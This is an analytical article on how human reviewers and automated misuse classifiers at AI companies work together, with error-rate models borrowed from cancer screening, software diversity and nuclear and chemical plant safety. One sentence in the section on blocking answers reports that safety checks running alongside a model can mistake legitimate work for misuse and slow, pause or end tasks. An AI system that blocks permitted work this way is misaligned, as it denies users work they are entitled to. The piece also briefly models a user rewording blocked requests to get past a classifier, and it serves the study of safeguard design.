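# Human reviewers as an independent check on automated misuse classifiers

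## How flagged AI use reaches a human reviewer

Companies that run AI chatbots forbid some uses, such as planning an attack or making a weapon. To enforce these rules, an automated system called a misuse classifier checks incoming traffic for conversations or accounts that break the rules or pose a danger, and human reviewers read some of the cases it flags. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both work this way. They need automation because there is far more traffic than any staff could read. Anthropic's classifiers must process trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), according to the company's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

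A reviewer at an AI company mostly sees a conversation because the classifier flagged it, and the classifier's verdict may be attached. By contrast, a power plant operator watches the gauges all day and can shut down the reactor if the automatic shutdown system fails. The reviewer's reliance on the classifier raises the question of how much protection she adds beyond it.

### From score to decision

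In a hypothetical case, a chatbot user complains on Monday about the supervisor who fired him. On Tuesday he asks when office buildings usually lock their doors. On Wednesday he asks whether a licence plate is enough to find out where somebody lives, and adds that the supervisor will be sorry. After each conversation, the classifier scores how strongly the text resembles planned violence on a scale from 0 to 1. The three scores are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.81. The company's staff have set the threshold at 0.75, so the classifier flags only Wednesday's conversation as possible misuse.

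The flagged conversation joins the review queue, and a human reviewer opens it some hours later. If older chats on the account contain chapters of a thriller about a clerk who stalks his boss, she will probably dismiss the case. If the user has plainly broken the rules but nothing suggests he means to act, she can ban him. In this case she finds a real name and a recent grievance, so she passes the case to a specialist. The specialist reads further back in the account and assesses how likely an attack is and how soon it might come. The specialist can still dismiss the case or only ban the user. If the danger looks real and imminent, the company contacts the police.

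OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes a similar process. OpenAI's detection tools include classifiers, reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in steps before answering), blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files. Trained staff then assess the flagged account or conversation, considering the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. They decide whether the user has broken the rules or may carry out violence, whether the case needs closer review, and whether they can dismiss it or lower its priority. OpenAI can extend a ban to a user's other accounts, and it tries to stop banned users from opening new ones.

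OpenAI's staff investigate only a limited subset of cases more deeply. They assess the risk against structured criteria and can consult mental health and behavioural experts. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Its criteria do not require the user to have specified a target, a means and a time, so someone like the man in the example, who never mentions a weapon, could still meet them.

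A referral to law enforcement passes the decision to people who know even less about the conversation. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes one case in which OpenAI passed information about a user to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police arrested a farmer whom they accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. The farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's queries, without ChatGPT's replies.

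### Blocking an answer and judging an account

Many systems also intervene in the user's chat before any person is involved. OpenAI's image generator has a monitor that checks every request before the system draws anything and checks the finished picture before the user can see it. Either check can stop the image. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models with special instructions or extra training. They can add instructions to the main model in the middle of a conversation to steer its answer away from, for example, malware. In a narrow set of cases, they stop the answer altogether.

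Deciding what to do about an account is separate from blocking an answer, and slower. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), when the company's filters judge a biology-related exchange unsafe, the system blocks the answer and starts an automated review, followed by human review "when needed". Suspending the account, investigating the user further and, in egregious cases, notifying the police all come later. Automated review comes between the first flag and the human reviewer, so some blocked exchanges may never reach a person.

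OpenAI's accounts of its general practice differ on whether people review everything its system flags. The April post describes trained staff assessing a conversation or account whenever the system flags it. In *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated six days later, OpenAI says only that its team "may review" flagged content. Neither document is a safe basis for assuming that a person reviews every flag.

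Some systems take no decisive action until a human agrees. OpenAI uses this arrangement for self-harm, which is a matter of user safety rather than misuse. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult name a friend or relative for the company to alert in a crisis. When the automated system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and encourages the user to reach out to that person directly. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at every case, aiming to do so in under an hour, and the company notifies the contact only if they confirm the concern.

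When a reviewer wrongly dismisses a real case, the consequences differ between the two systems. In the biology system, the dangerous answer stays blocked, but the company loses the chance to remove the user. In the Trusted Contact system, the friend never gets the message. If the classifier raises a false alarm, a reviewer can stop a needless notification in the Trusted Contact system, but in the biology system the block has already denied a harmless user an answer. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reported that the checks running alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can mistake legitimate work for misuse and then slow, pause or end a task, even when the work has nothing to do with security.

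The division between the two jobs is also changing. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when a user shows signs of fixating on violence. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* that the company may temporarily pause an account if ChatGPT ends several of its chats for that reason. A series of automatic decisions can therefore trigger a pause that affects the whole account.

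### Counting the errors

A miss, or false negative, is a real case of misuse that the safeguard fails to catch. A false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless case that it treats as misuse. Recall is the share of all real misuse that it catches, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are real misuse. Invented counts for a million conversations show how far apart recall and precision can lie:

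| | Real misuse | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 998,980 | 999,000 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier catches 80 of the 100 real cases, so its recall is 80%. Only 80 of the 1,000 conversations it flags are real cases, so its precision is 8%. Precision is low even though the classifier flags fewer than one in a thousand harmless conversations, because misuse is so rare that even a tiny error rate on harmless traffic fills the queue with false alarms.

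If a classifier flags 1,000 conversations, 80 of them real misuse, and misses another 20 real cases, its precision is 8% and its recall is 80%. A careful reviewer then correctly dismisses 900 of the 920 false alarms and wrongly dismisses 5 of the 80 real cases, so the company acts on 95 cases, 75 of them real. Precision rises to 79%, and the 900 people whose false alarms she dismissed keep their accounts, but recall falls to 75%. A reviewer who sees only flagged conversations cannot raise recall, only maintain or lower it, because the 20 missed cases never enter her queue.

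One way a reviewer can find conversations that the classifier let through is by opening the account's history, as OpenAI's reviewers may when they look for patterns over time. In the invented case, Wednesday's flag leads the reviewer to Tuesday's question about locked doors. This helps only with users who set off at least one flag.

Reviewers also help indirectly, because a company that has them to weed out false alarms can set a lower threshold than one whose classifier bans people by itself. Say a lower threshold catches 90 of the 100 real cases but produces 5,000 flags. Recall before review rises to 90%, partly thanks to the reviewers. But precision drops to 1.8%, and at five minutes a case, the reading time grows from 83 hours to 417. The gain lasts only if the company pays for those hours and reviewers stay alert through a queue in which about 98 of every 100 cases are harmless.

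Appeals do little for recall, because users appeal only after a company has acted against them. OpenAI lets users contest an enforcement action, which gives a wrongly banned person a second chance but doesn't reveal misuse the company missed.

### What makes a second safeguard worth having

Engineers have a vocabulary for systems with more than one safeguard, such as a power plant. An automatic system shuts the plant down if the pressure in a vessel exceeds a set limit. An operator in the control room can also shut it down using a separate switch.

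Suppose the automatic system and the operator each fail on one in a hundred dangerous rises in pressure. These rates can be multiplied only if the failures are independent, meaning that one safeguard's failure on a case does not change the chance that the other fails on it. Both then fail on one rise in ten thousand. But if the operator's display uses the same sensor as the automatic system and that sensor sticks, the system does nothing and the operator sees a normal pressure. This is a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail through one shared cause. In the worst case, where every failure comes from the sensor, both fail on one rise in a hundred, the same rate as either safeguard alone.

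The usual remedy is diversity, which means building safeguards differently so that they are unlikely to fail on the same case. The plant might give the operator a mechanical gauge on its own pipe. Diversity makes independence more plausible but does not guarantee it. The operator may see the gauge rising, notice that no alarm has sounded, and conclude that the gauge is broken. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, against other available evidence.

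A human reviewer adds some diversity to the detection of misuse. In its April post, OpenAI justifies contextual review on the grounds that automated systems may pick up signals of concern without fully capturing intent or nuance. A person can recognise that a conversation flagged for its vocabulary is a thriller or a bitter joke, which is a good reason to expect her to catch false alarms. But when the classifier misses a case and nothing else brings it to her, she is certain to miss it too, however good her judgement is. The plant's operator, by contrast, can read her gauge whether or not the automatic system has reacted.

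A reviewer can catch what the classifier missed only if the case reaches her without a classifier flag. OpenAI accepts reports from users and notices from outsiders. Anthropic's threat intelligence staff look for patterns that its detection systems might miss. They compare account activity with typical use, check the company's own systems against outside threat data, and watch forums where bad actors might gather. A company could also have its reviewers read a random sample of unflagged conversations. In the invented case, the supervisor might receive a threatening letter and report it, which would give a reviewer a reason to open the account even if Wednesday's score had been 0.70.

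### Where the classifier shapes the human decision

Most cases, however, reach a reviewer through the classifier, which continues to influence the review after it flags a case. Reviewers decide as part of a human channel, which includes the tools, information and procedures they use to reach and carry out a decision. The classifier can supply much of that information.

Selection is the classifier's influence on which cases a reviewer sees, how often, and in what order. The threshold determines which cases reach the reviewer. If the queue runs from the highest score to the lowest, the man whose case scored 0.81 waits behind every case at 0.95, including alarming but empty threats, and a reviewer may not get to him until Friday. The reviewer would have reached him sooner if the queue were in order of arrival. Selection also shapes reviewers' habits over time. A reviewer who has dismissed forty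 cases in a row may expect to dismiss the next one.

Priming occurs when seeing the classifier's verdict, score, label or summary influences a reviewer's judgement. Our reviewer might open a bare transcript, or she might find a label such as "threat, moderate confidence" above a three-line summary that mentions the licence plate but leaves out Tuesday's question about the doors. If she reads only the summary, she will miss that question. Summaries are useful because some misuse is visible only across many conversations. Anthropic watches for harmful cyber activity and misuse of computer control with a method called hierarchical summarization, in which a system summarizes individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for signs of trouble at the account level. This can expose an influence operation made up of thousands of innocuous posts, but any detail left out of the early summaries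 will also be missing from the later analysis.

The time available for each case also depends on the classifier. A reviewer with 200 cases in an eight-hour day has under two and a half minutes for each, and every false alarm uses up some of that day. A company might reserve longer slots for cases with high scores. This is sensible when the scores are accurate, but it gives the least scrutiny to real misuse with a misleadingly low score, where the classifier most needs correcting.

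In its April post, OpenAI discloses that flags bring cases to reviewers, but not how it orders the queue, whether reviewers see a score or a machine-written summary, or how long they have. Those details may well differ from team to team, and they affect how much credit reviewers can be given in a safety argument for reducing risk. To credit its reviewers with catching misuse that the classifier misses, a company would have to know how often such cases reach them by a route independent of the classifier, and how often reviewers then recognise the misuse. It would also have to subtract the real cases that the classifier flagged and a reviewer dismissed.

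## Probability models of a classifier and a reviewer working together

Suppose a classifier misses one dangerous case in ten, and a reviewer wrongly dismisses one dangerous case in ten. If the reviewer sees only what the classifier flags, the company fails to act on 19 dangerous cases in a hundred. Multiplying the two error rates gives one in a hundred, but that assumes that both examine every case and that either can raise the alarm. A model from cancer screening drops those assumptions and needs only a small change to fit misuse review.

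### A computer and a human reader looking for cancer

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) models a screening programme in which a computer marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. A trained human reader looks at the original and the marked copy, then decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. The equations cover only patients who have cancer, so the only possible error is failing to recall a patient.

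The machine fails on a patient (Mf) if it leaves the cancer unmarked, and succeeds (Ms) if it marks it. The human fails (Hf) if she does not recall the patient. The probability of a miss is

P(Hf) = P(Hf|Ms) × P(Ms) + P(Hf|Mf) × P(Mf)

The vertical bar means "given that". P(Hf|Ms) is the chance that the reader misses a cancer the machine has marked, perhaps because she looks at the area and judges it harmless. P(Hf|Mf) is the chance that she misses a cancer the machine did not mark. P(Ms) and P(Mf) are the machine's success and failure rates, which add up to 1.

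Strigini and colleagues first considered a model in which the reader searches the film alone, checks the machine's marks for anything she overlooked, and then judges what she has found. They doubted that readers work in separate steps, and suspected that a mark might change a reader's opinion of an area she had already noticed. Their final equation makes no assumption about how the marks affect her, because the two conditional probabilities already include any effect.

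The difference between those probabilities is t(x) = P(Hf|Mf) − P(Hf|Ms), where x is a class of similar cases. Strigini and colleagues call it an "importance index" or, more cautiously, a "coherence index", since it measures how closely the reader's success follows the machine's. If t is 1, the reader is right exactly when the machine is right. If t is 0, she does equally well whether the machine succeeds or fails. Even then, she might do better with no machine, for instance if she ignores the marks but finds them distracting.

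With t, the equation for one class of cases becomes

P(Hf) = P(Hf|Ms) + P(Mf) × t

The first term is the miss rate that would remain even with a perfect machine, unless the reader also changed. The second term is the amount that the machine's failures add to that rate.

### Why the better-looking improvement helps less

Strigini and colleagues illustrate the model with invented but realistic rates for easy and difficult cancers:

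| | Easy | Difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in ordinary screening | 90% | 10% |
| Machine fails | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses when the machine fails | 18% | 90% |
| Reader misses when the machine succeeds | 14% | 40% |
| Coherence index t | 0.04 | 0.50 |

The reader misses 14.3% of the easy cancers and 60.5% of the difficult ones. Weighted by how common each class is, these rates give an overall miss probability of 18.9%.

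Suppose the designers can cut the machine's failure rate to a tenth of its present level, but only for one class of cancer. Improving the machine on difficult cancers lowers the overall probability of failure to 0.171, while improving it on easy ones lowers it only to 0.187, even though easy cancers are nine times as common.

The coherence index explains the difference. On easy cancers, the reader does almost as well without a correct mark, so removing one machine failure prevents only 0.04 misses on average. On difficult cancers it prevents 0.5, which more than makes up for there being fewer failures to remove. Even if the machine never failed on either class, the overall figure would still be 0.166.

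In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) studied people who work alongside an automatic alarm. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues report in *Computer Aided Detection* that Sorkin and Woods concluded that tuning the machine as if it worked alone does not always give the best result for the pair.

Averages over all cases can hide the problem. In ordinary screening, the machine in the example fails on 10.4% of cancers and the average t is 0.086. Multiplying those two figures and adding the floor of 0.166 gives 0.175, which is 0.014 too low. The difference is the covariance between the machine's failure rate and t. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and equals the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive here because the machine fails most often on the cancers where its failures do the most damage.

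The model has three limits. A high t does not prove that the machine influences the reader, because a class may mix obvious cases that both get right with obscure ones that both get wrong. The rates can also change if readers grow less attentive as the machine improves, although Strigini and colleagues point out that cancers are so rare in screening that readers might not notice the improvement. Finally, the overall miss rate depends on the mix of cases. In a trial where 20% of the cancers were difficult, the same reader and machine would miss 23.5% of cancers instead of 18.9%.

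### A reviewer who sees only flagged cases

The mammogram reader sees every patient's film, marked or not, but a misuse reviewer may see only flagged conversations. To apply the equation to such a reviewer, let Mf mean that the classifier fails to flag a dangerous conversation, and Hf that the company takes no action on it. The reviewer cannot act on a conversation she never sees, so P(Hf|Mf) = 1.

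Call the classifier's miss rate m, and call the reviewer's rate of dismissing real cases d. The equation becomes

total miss rate = m + (1 − m)d

The first term is the share of dangerous cases that never reach her, and the second is the share that reach her but are dismissed. Since neither term can be negative, the total cannot fall below m. The coherence index is now 1 − d, so a reviewer who never dismisses a real case has an index of 1, and her results on dangerous cases are exactly the classifier's.

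Doctors use the same arrangement when they give a second test only to patients who test positive on the first. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) calls this rule "believe the negative", because one negative result is enough to clear the patient. It also points out that a poor first test damages the whole sequence even if the second test is excellent, because the patients it wrongly clears never take the second one.

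*Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on tests for tropical diseases, gives the formulas for combining two independent tests. The share of sick people identified by both tests is the product of the shares each identifies, so if the first detects 95% and the second detects 80%, the pair finds only 76%. But the second test clears many healthy people whom the first wrongly flagged, and it is practical even if it is slow and expensive, because few people need it. Human review appeals to AI companies for the same reasons.

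Suppose a million conversations include 100 dangerous ones. The classifier has a recall of 90% and flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. The reviewer confirms 85% of the real cases she sees and 5% of the harmless ones. On average, the results are:

| | Classifier alone | Classifier, then reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases acted on | 90 | 76.5 |
| Dangerous cases missed | 10 | 23.5 |
| Harmless cases acted on | about 1,000 | about 50 |

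The number of missed cases more than doubles, because the reviewer dismisses 13.5 of the 90 real cases in her queue. Wrongful actions fall by 95%. She spares about 70 harmless users for each real offender she lets go, which is probably a good trade-off if the offence is spam and the penalty is a permanent ban, but looks much worse if the user is planning a poisoning.

Better training could bring the 23.5 misses down towards 10 but no further. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) models how to set thresholds and review budgets, assuming that reviewers never make mistakes. This assumption is deliberate and isolates the effects of the threshold, the scores and the budget. A company that used it to estimate its safety would count 10 misses in this example and overlook the other 13.5.

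The formula also assumes that reviewers open every flagged case. If they have time for only 80% of the flags, chosen at random, they see 72 of the 90 real cases and confirm about 61, so misses rise to about 39.

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022 and found that 0.29% were hateful. They then simulated moderators reviewing tweets in order of classifier score, starting with the highest. Even with the best classifiers, moderators who stopped after the top 3.2% of tweets would see only about half of the hateful ones. With the moderator numbers that Twitter had reported, the simulated system prevented only 24.5% of users' exposure to hate, on average across six languages. The simulation assumed a more labour-intensive review than platforms probably use, so real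 moderators might get further down the list.

Extra reviewers reduce misses in a ranked list like this one by reading further down it. With a fixed threshold, they can clear a backlog of flags, but they never see the cases below the threshold.

### If the classifier blocks the answer first

Now suppose the classifier blocks an answer as soon as it flags the conversation, and the reviewer decides only whether to ban the user. OpenAI's biology safeguards work roughly this way. The same rates then give different totals for answers and for accounts.

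Ten dangerous users get their answer because the classifier missed them, and the reviewer's mistakes do not add to that number. Those ten also keep their accounts, as do the 13.5 dangerous users whose cases the reviewer dismissed, for a total of 23.5. Among harmless users, about 1,000 lose an answer and about 50 lose their accounts.

If her dismissal also releases the blocked answer, the 13.5 dangerous users she cleared get their answers, and the total returns to 23.5.

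Even when the block stands, a dangerous user who keeps his account can reword the request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting past the classifier, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 65% of the time. That figure is inexact because one person's attempts are probably too similar to be independent. Still, counting only blocked answers understates the harm of wrongly dismissing a case.

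### Adding a route that does not need a flag

Total misses can fall below m only if some cases reach the reviewer without a flag. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes content-moderation systems in which either a user's report or a classifier's flag can start a case.

Suppose half of the dangerous cases are crude, such as an open request for help with poisoning a colleague. The other half are disguised, perhaps as research for a novel spread over several days. The classifier misses 2% of the crude cases and 18% of the disguised ones. A second route, such as outside tips, misses more of both:

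| | Crude | Disguised | All dangerous cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier misses | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Other route misses | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Both miss | 0.2% | 12.6% | 6.4% |

Multiplying the overall miss rates, 10% and 40%, gives a 4% chance that the classifier and the reviewer both miss a dangerous case. The true figure is 6.4%, even though the example treats their misses as independent within each group. The extra 2.4 percentage points are the covariance between their misses, which is positive because disguised cases are harder for both.

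The same pattern appears in the ten cases per hundred that the classifier misses, of which one is crude and nine are disguised. A miss therefore strongly suggests that the case is hard, and the other route fails on 64% of these cases instead of its usual 40%.

Software engineers met this problem when they had separate teams write the same program, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* reviews a 1985 model by Eckhardt and Lee, who gave every input a difficulty, defined as the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Even if two programs fail independently on each input, they fail together across all inputs more often than multiplying their overall failure rates would predict, because some inputs are more difficult than others.

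The effect can be very large when failures are rare. In an invented example from the review, a random program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on about 0.003% of inputs, but the true figure is 0.37%, or 110 times as high. All the failures fall on just 1% of the traffic.

A second safeguard can be worth having even if its failures are correlated with those of the first. Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written programs on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently. Even so, groups of three programs deciding by majority vote were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs.

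Covariance can also be negative. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) analyses an experiment in which students looked for 16 planted faults in two simulated railway signalling programs, some by reading the code and others by testing it. The code readers missed 70% of the faults in the code for train routes, while the testers missed 29%. On the other faults, the code readers missed 33% and the testers 55%. One reader and one tester together would miss 18.9% of all the faults, slightly fewer than the 20.6% expected if they missed faults independently.

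A company could look for the same advantage when it chooses a second route to its reviewers. Suppose the other route in the example missed 70% of the crude cases and only 10% of the disguised ones. Its overall miss rate would still be 40%, but the share of dangerous cases missed by both it and the classifier would fall from 6.4% to 1.6%. Reports from intended victims might have this pattern of misses, since a threatening letter is just as alarming however carefully the sender worded his questions to a chatbot.

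However, two groups may be too few to capture the variation in difficulty. When Littlewood and colleagues sorted the railway faults into just two types, they calculated that two code readers would both miss 20.7% of the faults. The calculation from individual faults gave 24.4%, because difficulty also varied within each type. Splitting misuse into only crude and disguised cases could similarly underestimate how often the classifier and the reviewer both miss it.

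### What the reviewer makes of the extra cases

A reviewer still has to recognise a case that arrives by another route. So far the model has assumed that she dismisses 15% of real cases, whatever their kind. It is more plausible that she dismisses, say, 5% of crude cases and 25% of disguised ones.

In the flagged queue, this change slightly improves the result. Of the 90 real cases there, 49 are crude and 41 are disguised, and she dismisses 12.7 of the 90 instead of 13.5. Total misses without the other route fall from 23.5 to 22.7. Shared difficulty helps here because the classifier already misses some of the cases she would have misjudged, and a case that both would get wrong counts as only one miss. Fanshawe and colleagues explain that positive correlation on real cases helps when both tests must be positive and hurts when either one is enough.

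Her record in the queue is therefore a poor guide to how she would handle the cases the classifier misses. She dismisses 14% of the real cases in the queue, but she would dismiss 23% of the ten that the classifier missed, because nine of those are disguised. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same pattern in medicine. If two tests tend to agree, the second detects a larger share of the sick people the first one found than of those it missed.

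The second route delivers 3.6 of the ten missed cases, mostly disguised ones, and the reviewer confirms 2.9 of them, so total misses fall from 22.7 to 19.8. This gain is useful, but it is little more than half of the roughly 5.1 a company might expect from the overall rates, under which the route would deliver six of the ten cases and the reviewer would confirm 85% of those.

Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations would recover even less. The classifier leaves about 999,000 conversations unflagged, and only ten of them are dangerous. Reviewers would have to read about 100,000 to find one, which would take more than 8,000 hours at five minutes each. To recover missed cases, reviewers need some other way to choose which conversations to read.

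Reviewing unflagged cases is more productive when errors are common. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated checks on applications for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. In the simulation, an AI system flags 80% of the errors visible in the paperwork but cannot detect others, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. Of 27 jurisdictions where at least 6% of the money paid out was in error, 19 got below 6% when reviewers checked only the AI's flags. Massachusetts did not, because its reviewers ran out of errors the AI could detect.

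When reviewers also searched unflagged cases, starting with those that a separate statistical model rated riskiest, 26 of the 27 jurisdictions reached the target. The extra search also made the result less sensitive to assumptions about which errors the AI could detect. Under narrower and broader assumptions, 25 to 27 jurisdictions reached the target with the extra search, compared with 14 to 27 with flags alone. All these figures depend on assumed detection and correction rates, which Chohlas-Wood did not test on real case files.

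A model can later influence even a review route that begins without a flag. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* describes systems in which cases wait in queues ordered partly by predicted severity. If the severity model has the same weakness as the classifier, it may place a report about a well-disguised case near the bottom of the queue.

What the reviewer sees on her screen can have a similar effect. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) applies the covariance formula to AI systems that write and check software, and argues that independence is a property of a pair of safeguards, not of either one alone. He proposes measuring it by dividing the rate at which both fail by the rate expected if they were independent. For the classifier and the other route in the example, this ratio is 6.4 divided by 4, or 1.6. A ratio of 1 would mean independence.

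Ghanem adds that a reviewer who reads the classifier's verdict before forming her own view is no longer independent of it. Suppose a tip leads her to a disguised case, and her screen shows that the classifier did not flag it. If seeing this raises her dismissal rate for disguised cases from 25% to 50%, she confirms 2.2 of the 3.6 cases that reach her by the other route, instead of 2.9.

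## Engineering and legal rules on relying on a human

A company that wants to count its reviewers as a separate safeguard needs a standard for when a person qualifies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has detailed guidance on when a nuclear plant may rely on an operator if an automatic system fails. Most of it concerns what the operator can see, what she can reach and how long she has to act. European law requires people to take part in some automated decisions, but mainly to protect people whom a machine might treat wrongly.

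### Two meanings of human diversity

The term "human diversity" can mislead here because Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (1994), a guide written for the NRC, uses it for differences among the people who create and maintain safety systems. A technician who calibrates every copy of an instrument may make the same mistake each time, so a plant can assign the copies to different technicians. It can also have separate teams design separate systems, in the hope that the teams make different errors.

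Preckshot ranks the ways of achieving human diversity from most to least effective: a different design company, a different management team in the same company, different engineers or programmers, and different testers or installers. Managers matter so much because they control the budget and the working culture. But a firm brought in for diversity may be new to nuclear work and make basic errors that a more experienced one would avoid.

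Preckshot's definition includes people's effect on the "operation" of safety systems, but the examples and the ranking cover only designers, managers, testers and maintenance staff. The control-room operator appears elsewhere in the guide, as part of the plant's monitoring system, which is one of four lines of defence alongside the normal controls, the automatic shutdown and the emergency cooling. Monitoring is the slowest of the four but also the most flexible, because operators can work out a response to something nobody planned for, provided their instruments are accurate.

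A misuse reviewer resembles the operator, since she makes decisions about live cases. Human diversity in Preckshot's sense concerns the people who design the classifier and the reviewer's instructions. If one policy team writes both the classifier's instructions and the reviewers' handbook, and leaves the same kind of misuse out of both, the reviewer and the classifier may make the same mistake, even though one is a person and the other a machine. Training the classifier on reviewers' past decisions could have a similar effect, because the classifier would learn to ignore the kinds of cases they tend to dismiss.

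Preckshot considers the importance of human diversity harder to assess than that of the other five kinds of diversity in the guide, which include differences in equipment and software. Yet according to the NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010), plant owners who applied the method to new digital systems typically concluded that human diversity was the kind they could use with the least regulatory uncertainty.

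Preckshot also warns that diversity cannot replace independence. If two safeguards depend on each other, analysts must assume that they fail together, however different they are.

### When an operator counts as a backup

Nuclear plants install several copies of a digital safety system so that one broken part does not disable the rest. But if every copy runs the same software, one hidden defect can disable them all. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) gives the agency's staff guidance on judging a plant's protection against such failures, but a plant owner may propose another approach.

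To show by testing that a system has no hidden defects, its owner must test every possible combination of inputs in every possible sequence. That may be feasible for a very simple device, but not for a classifier that reads free text. An AI company therefore has to assume that its classifier will miss some cases and ask what else would catch them.

For a reactor, the answer can be an operator. Preckshot's guide sets four conditions:

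- The failure must not impair any part of the manual action, including the information the operator needs.
- The operator must have enough information.
- She must have enough time to analyse the situation, decide and act.
- She must also have enough time and information to notice and correct her own likely mistakes.

The NRC adds that the equipment the operator uses must be unlikely to fail from the same cause as the automatic system. Her controls should connect downstream of anything the failure could affect. For example, a switch wired directly to the pump still works after the control software crashes, while a button that sends its command through that software does not. She must be able to reach the equipment under accident conditions, and the owner must show that the action is feasible and reliable.

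Under a separate requirement, the main control room should have independent displays and manual controls for critical functions such as cooling the reactor core. Plant procedures must set out the manual actions, and operators must train for them.

The NRC's guidance also covers failures that leave operators uninformed without disabling any protective equipment. If a plant replaces its alarm panels with digital ones and they fail, the operators may not realise that they need to act. An analyst can assume that they will certainly fail to act, or can argue for a lower probability, perhaps because other instruments would reveal the problem. Similarly, a reviewer who sees only the review queue has no way to learn of a dangerous conversation that the classifier misses.

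The comparison is imperfect because an operator watches one plant, while a chatbot company may handle millions of private conversations. Letting reviewers see them all would be impractical and intrusive, and few companies would want to apply nuclear standards to spam. But these differences don't make the reviewer more independent, so they are reasons to claim less protection from human review.

### Time available and time required

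The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluating Credited Manual Operator Actions* (2016) describes how to calculate whether operators have enough time to act. The plant owner works out how long the operators have before the plant exceeds a safety limit, then estimates how long they need. The estimate covers each step, such as acknowledging an alarm, finding the right procedure, checking a valve and starting a pump, as well as diagnosis, communication and walking. The owner may include only alarms and controls that would still work during the accident, and must assume minimum staffing unless it can justify calling in more people.

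The time available must exceed the time required by some margin. One acceptable margin is the longest time needed to recover from any single plausible mistake by an operator. If the margin is short, for instance under 30 minutes, the NRC looks more closely.

A similar calculation is possible for misuse review. Suppose a user plans an attack for 9 a.m. on Friday, and the classifier flags his conversation at 9 p.m. on Wednesday, which gives the company 36 hours to act. The case waits 20 hours in the queue, a reviewer and a specialist together take three hours, and reaching the right police force takes another two, leaving a margin of 11 hours. If the reviewer's most likely mistake is to send the case to the wrong team, and the case takes 12 hours to come back, the margin is too short.

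The NRC does not accept time estimates alone. It recommends a preliminary check by people who did not do the original analysis. The owner then tests the crews in real time on a simulator that closely matches the plant. The crews' average time must not exceed the estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must fit within the time available. For failures of digital protection systems, the simulations should cover a range of faults, including failed displays and controls.

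If the crews fail, the owner must change the design, and should consider automation if no manual approach works. If the crews pass, the owner must keep monitoring whether operators can still perform the action, because changes to equipment, procedures or training could invalidate the result.

An AI company could time its reviewers on flagged cases to learn a lot about their speed and judgement. But to test whether they catch what the classifier misses, it would have to include dangerous conversations that the classifier had not flagged and see whether any reached a reviewer in time.

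The test should also reflect normal workloads. According to the NRC's staffing guidance, heavy workloads can delay tasks or make people overlook them. Even a crew that finishes on time may have no capacity left for a complication. Too little work can also be harmful, especially in highly automated plants, because operators stop paying attention. A misuse reviewer may face both problems at once if her queue is long and almost nothing in it is dangerous.

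### Credit for answering an alarm

Operators in chemical plants often act in response to an alarm, so they are a closer match for a reviewer who acts on flags. Engineers in that industry commonly use a method called layer of protection analysis. They estimate how often a fault would cause an accident if nothing stopped it, then multiply that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failing when needed. They include a safeguard in the calculation only if it is independent of the original fault and of the other safeguards.

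Engineers usually assume that an operator's response to an alarm reduces risk by at most a factor of ten, which means that the response fails at least one time in ten. Even this assumption normally requires a clear alarm, a specific written response, training and enough time to respond. To claim a larger reduction, a plant generally has to build and maintain the alarm to the standards of an automatic safety system and justify its assumptions about the operator.

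Suppose a tank would overflow once every ten years without safeguards. An automatic shut-off fails one time in a hundred, and the operator's response to a separate alarm fails one time in ten. If these failures are independent, the tank overflows once in 10,000 years. But if the shut-off and the alarm share a level sensor, and that sensor causes every failure of the shut-off, the tank overflows once in 1,000 years and the operator adds no protection.

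The credit covers the whole chain, which includes the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the valve she closes. Engineers count the alarm and the operator as one layer because she cannot respond to an alarm that never sounds. A classifier and a reviewer who sees only its flags also form a single layer. In the previous section's example, such a pair missed 23.5% of dangerous cases, more than twice the 10% failure rate that chemical engineers normally assume for an alarm response.

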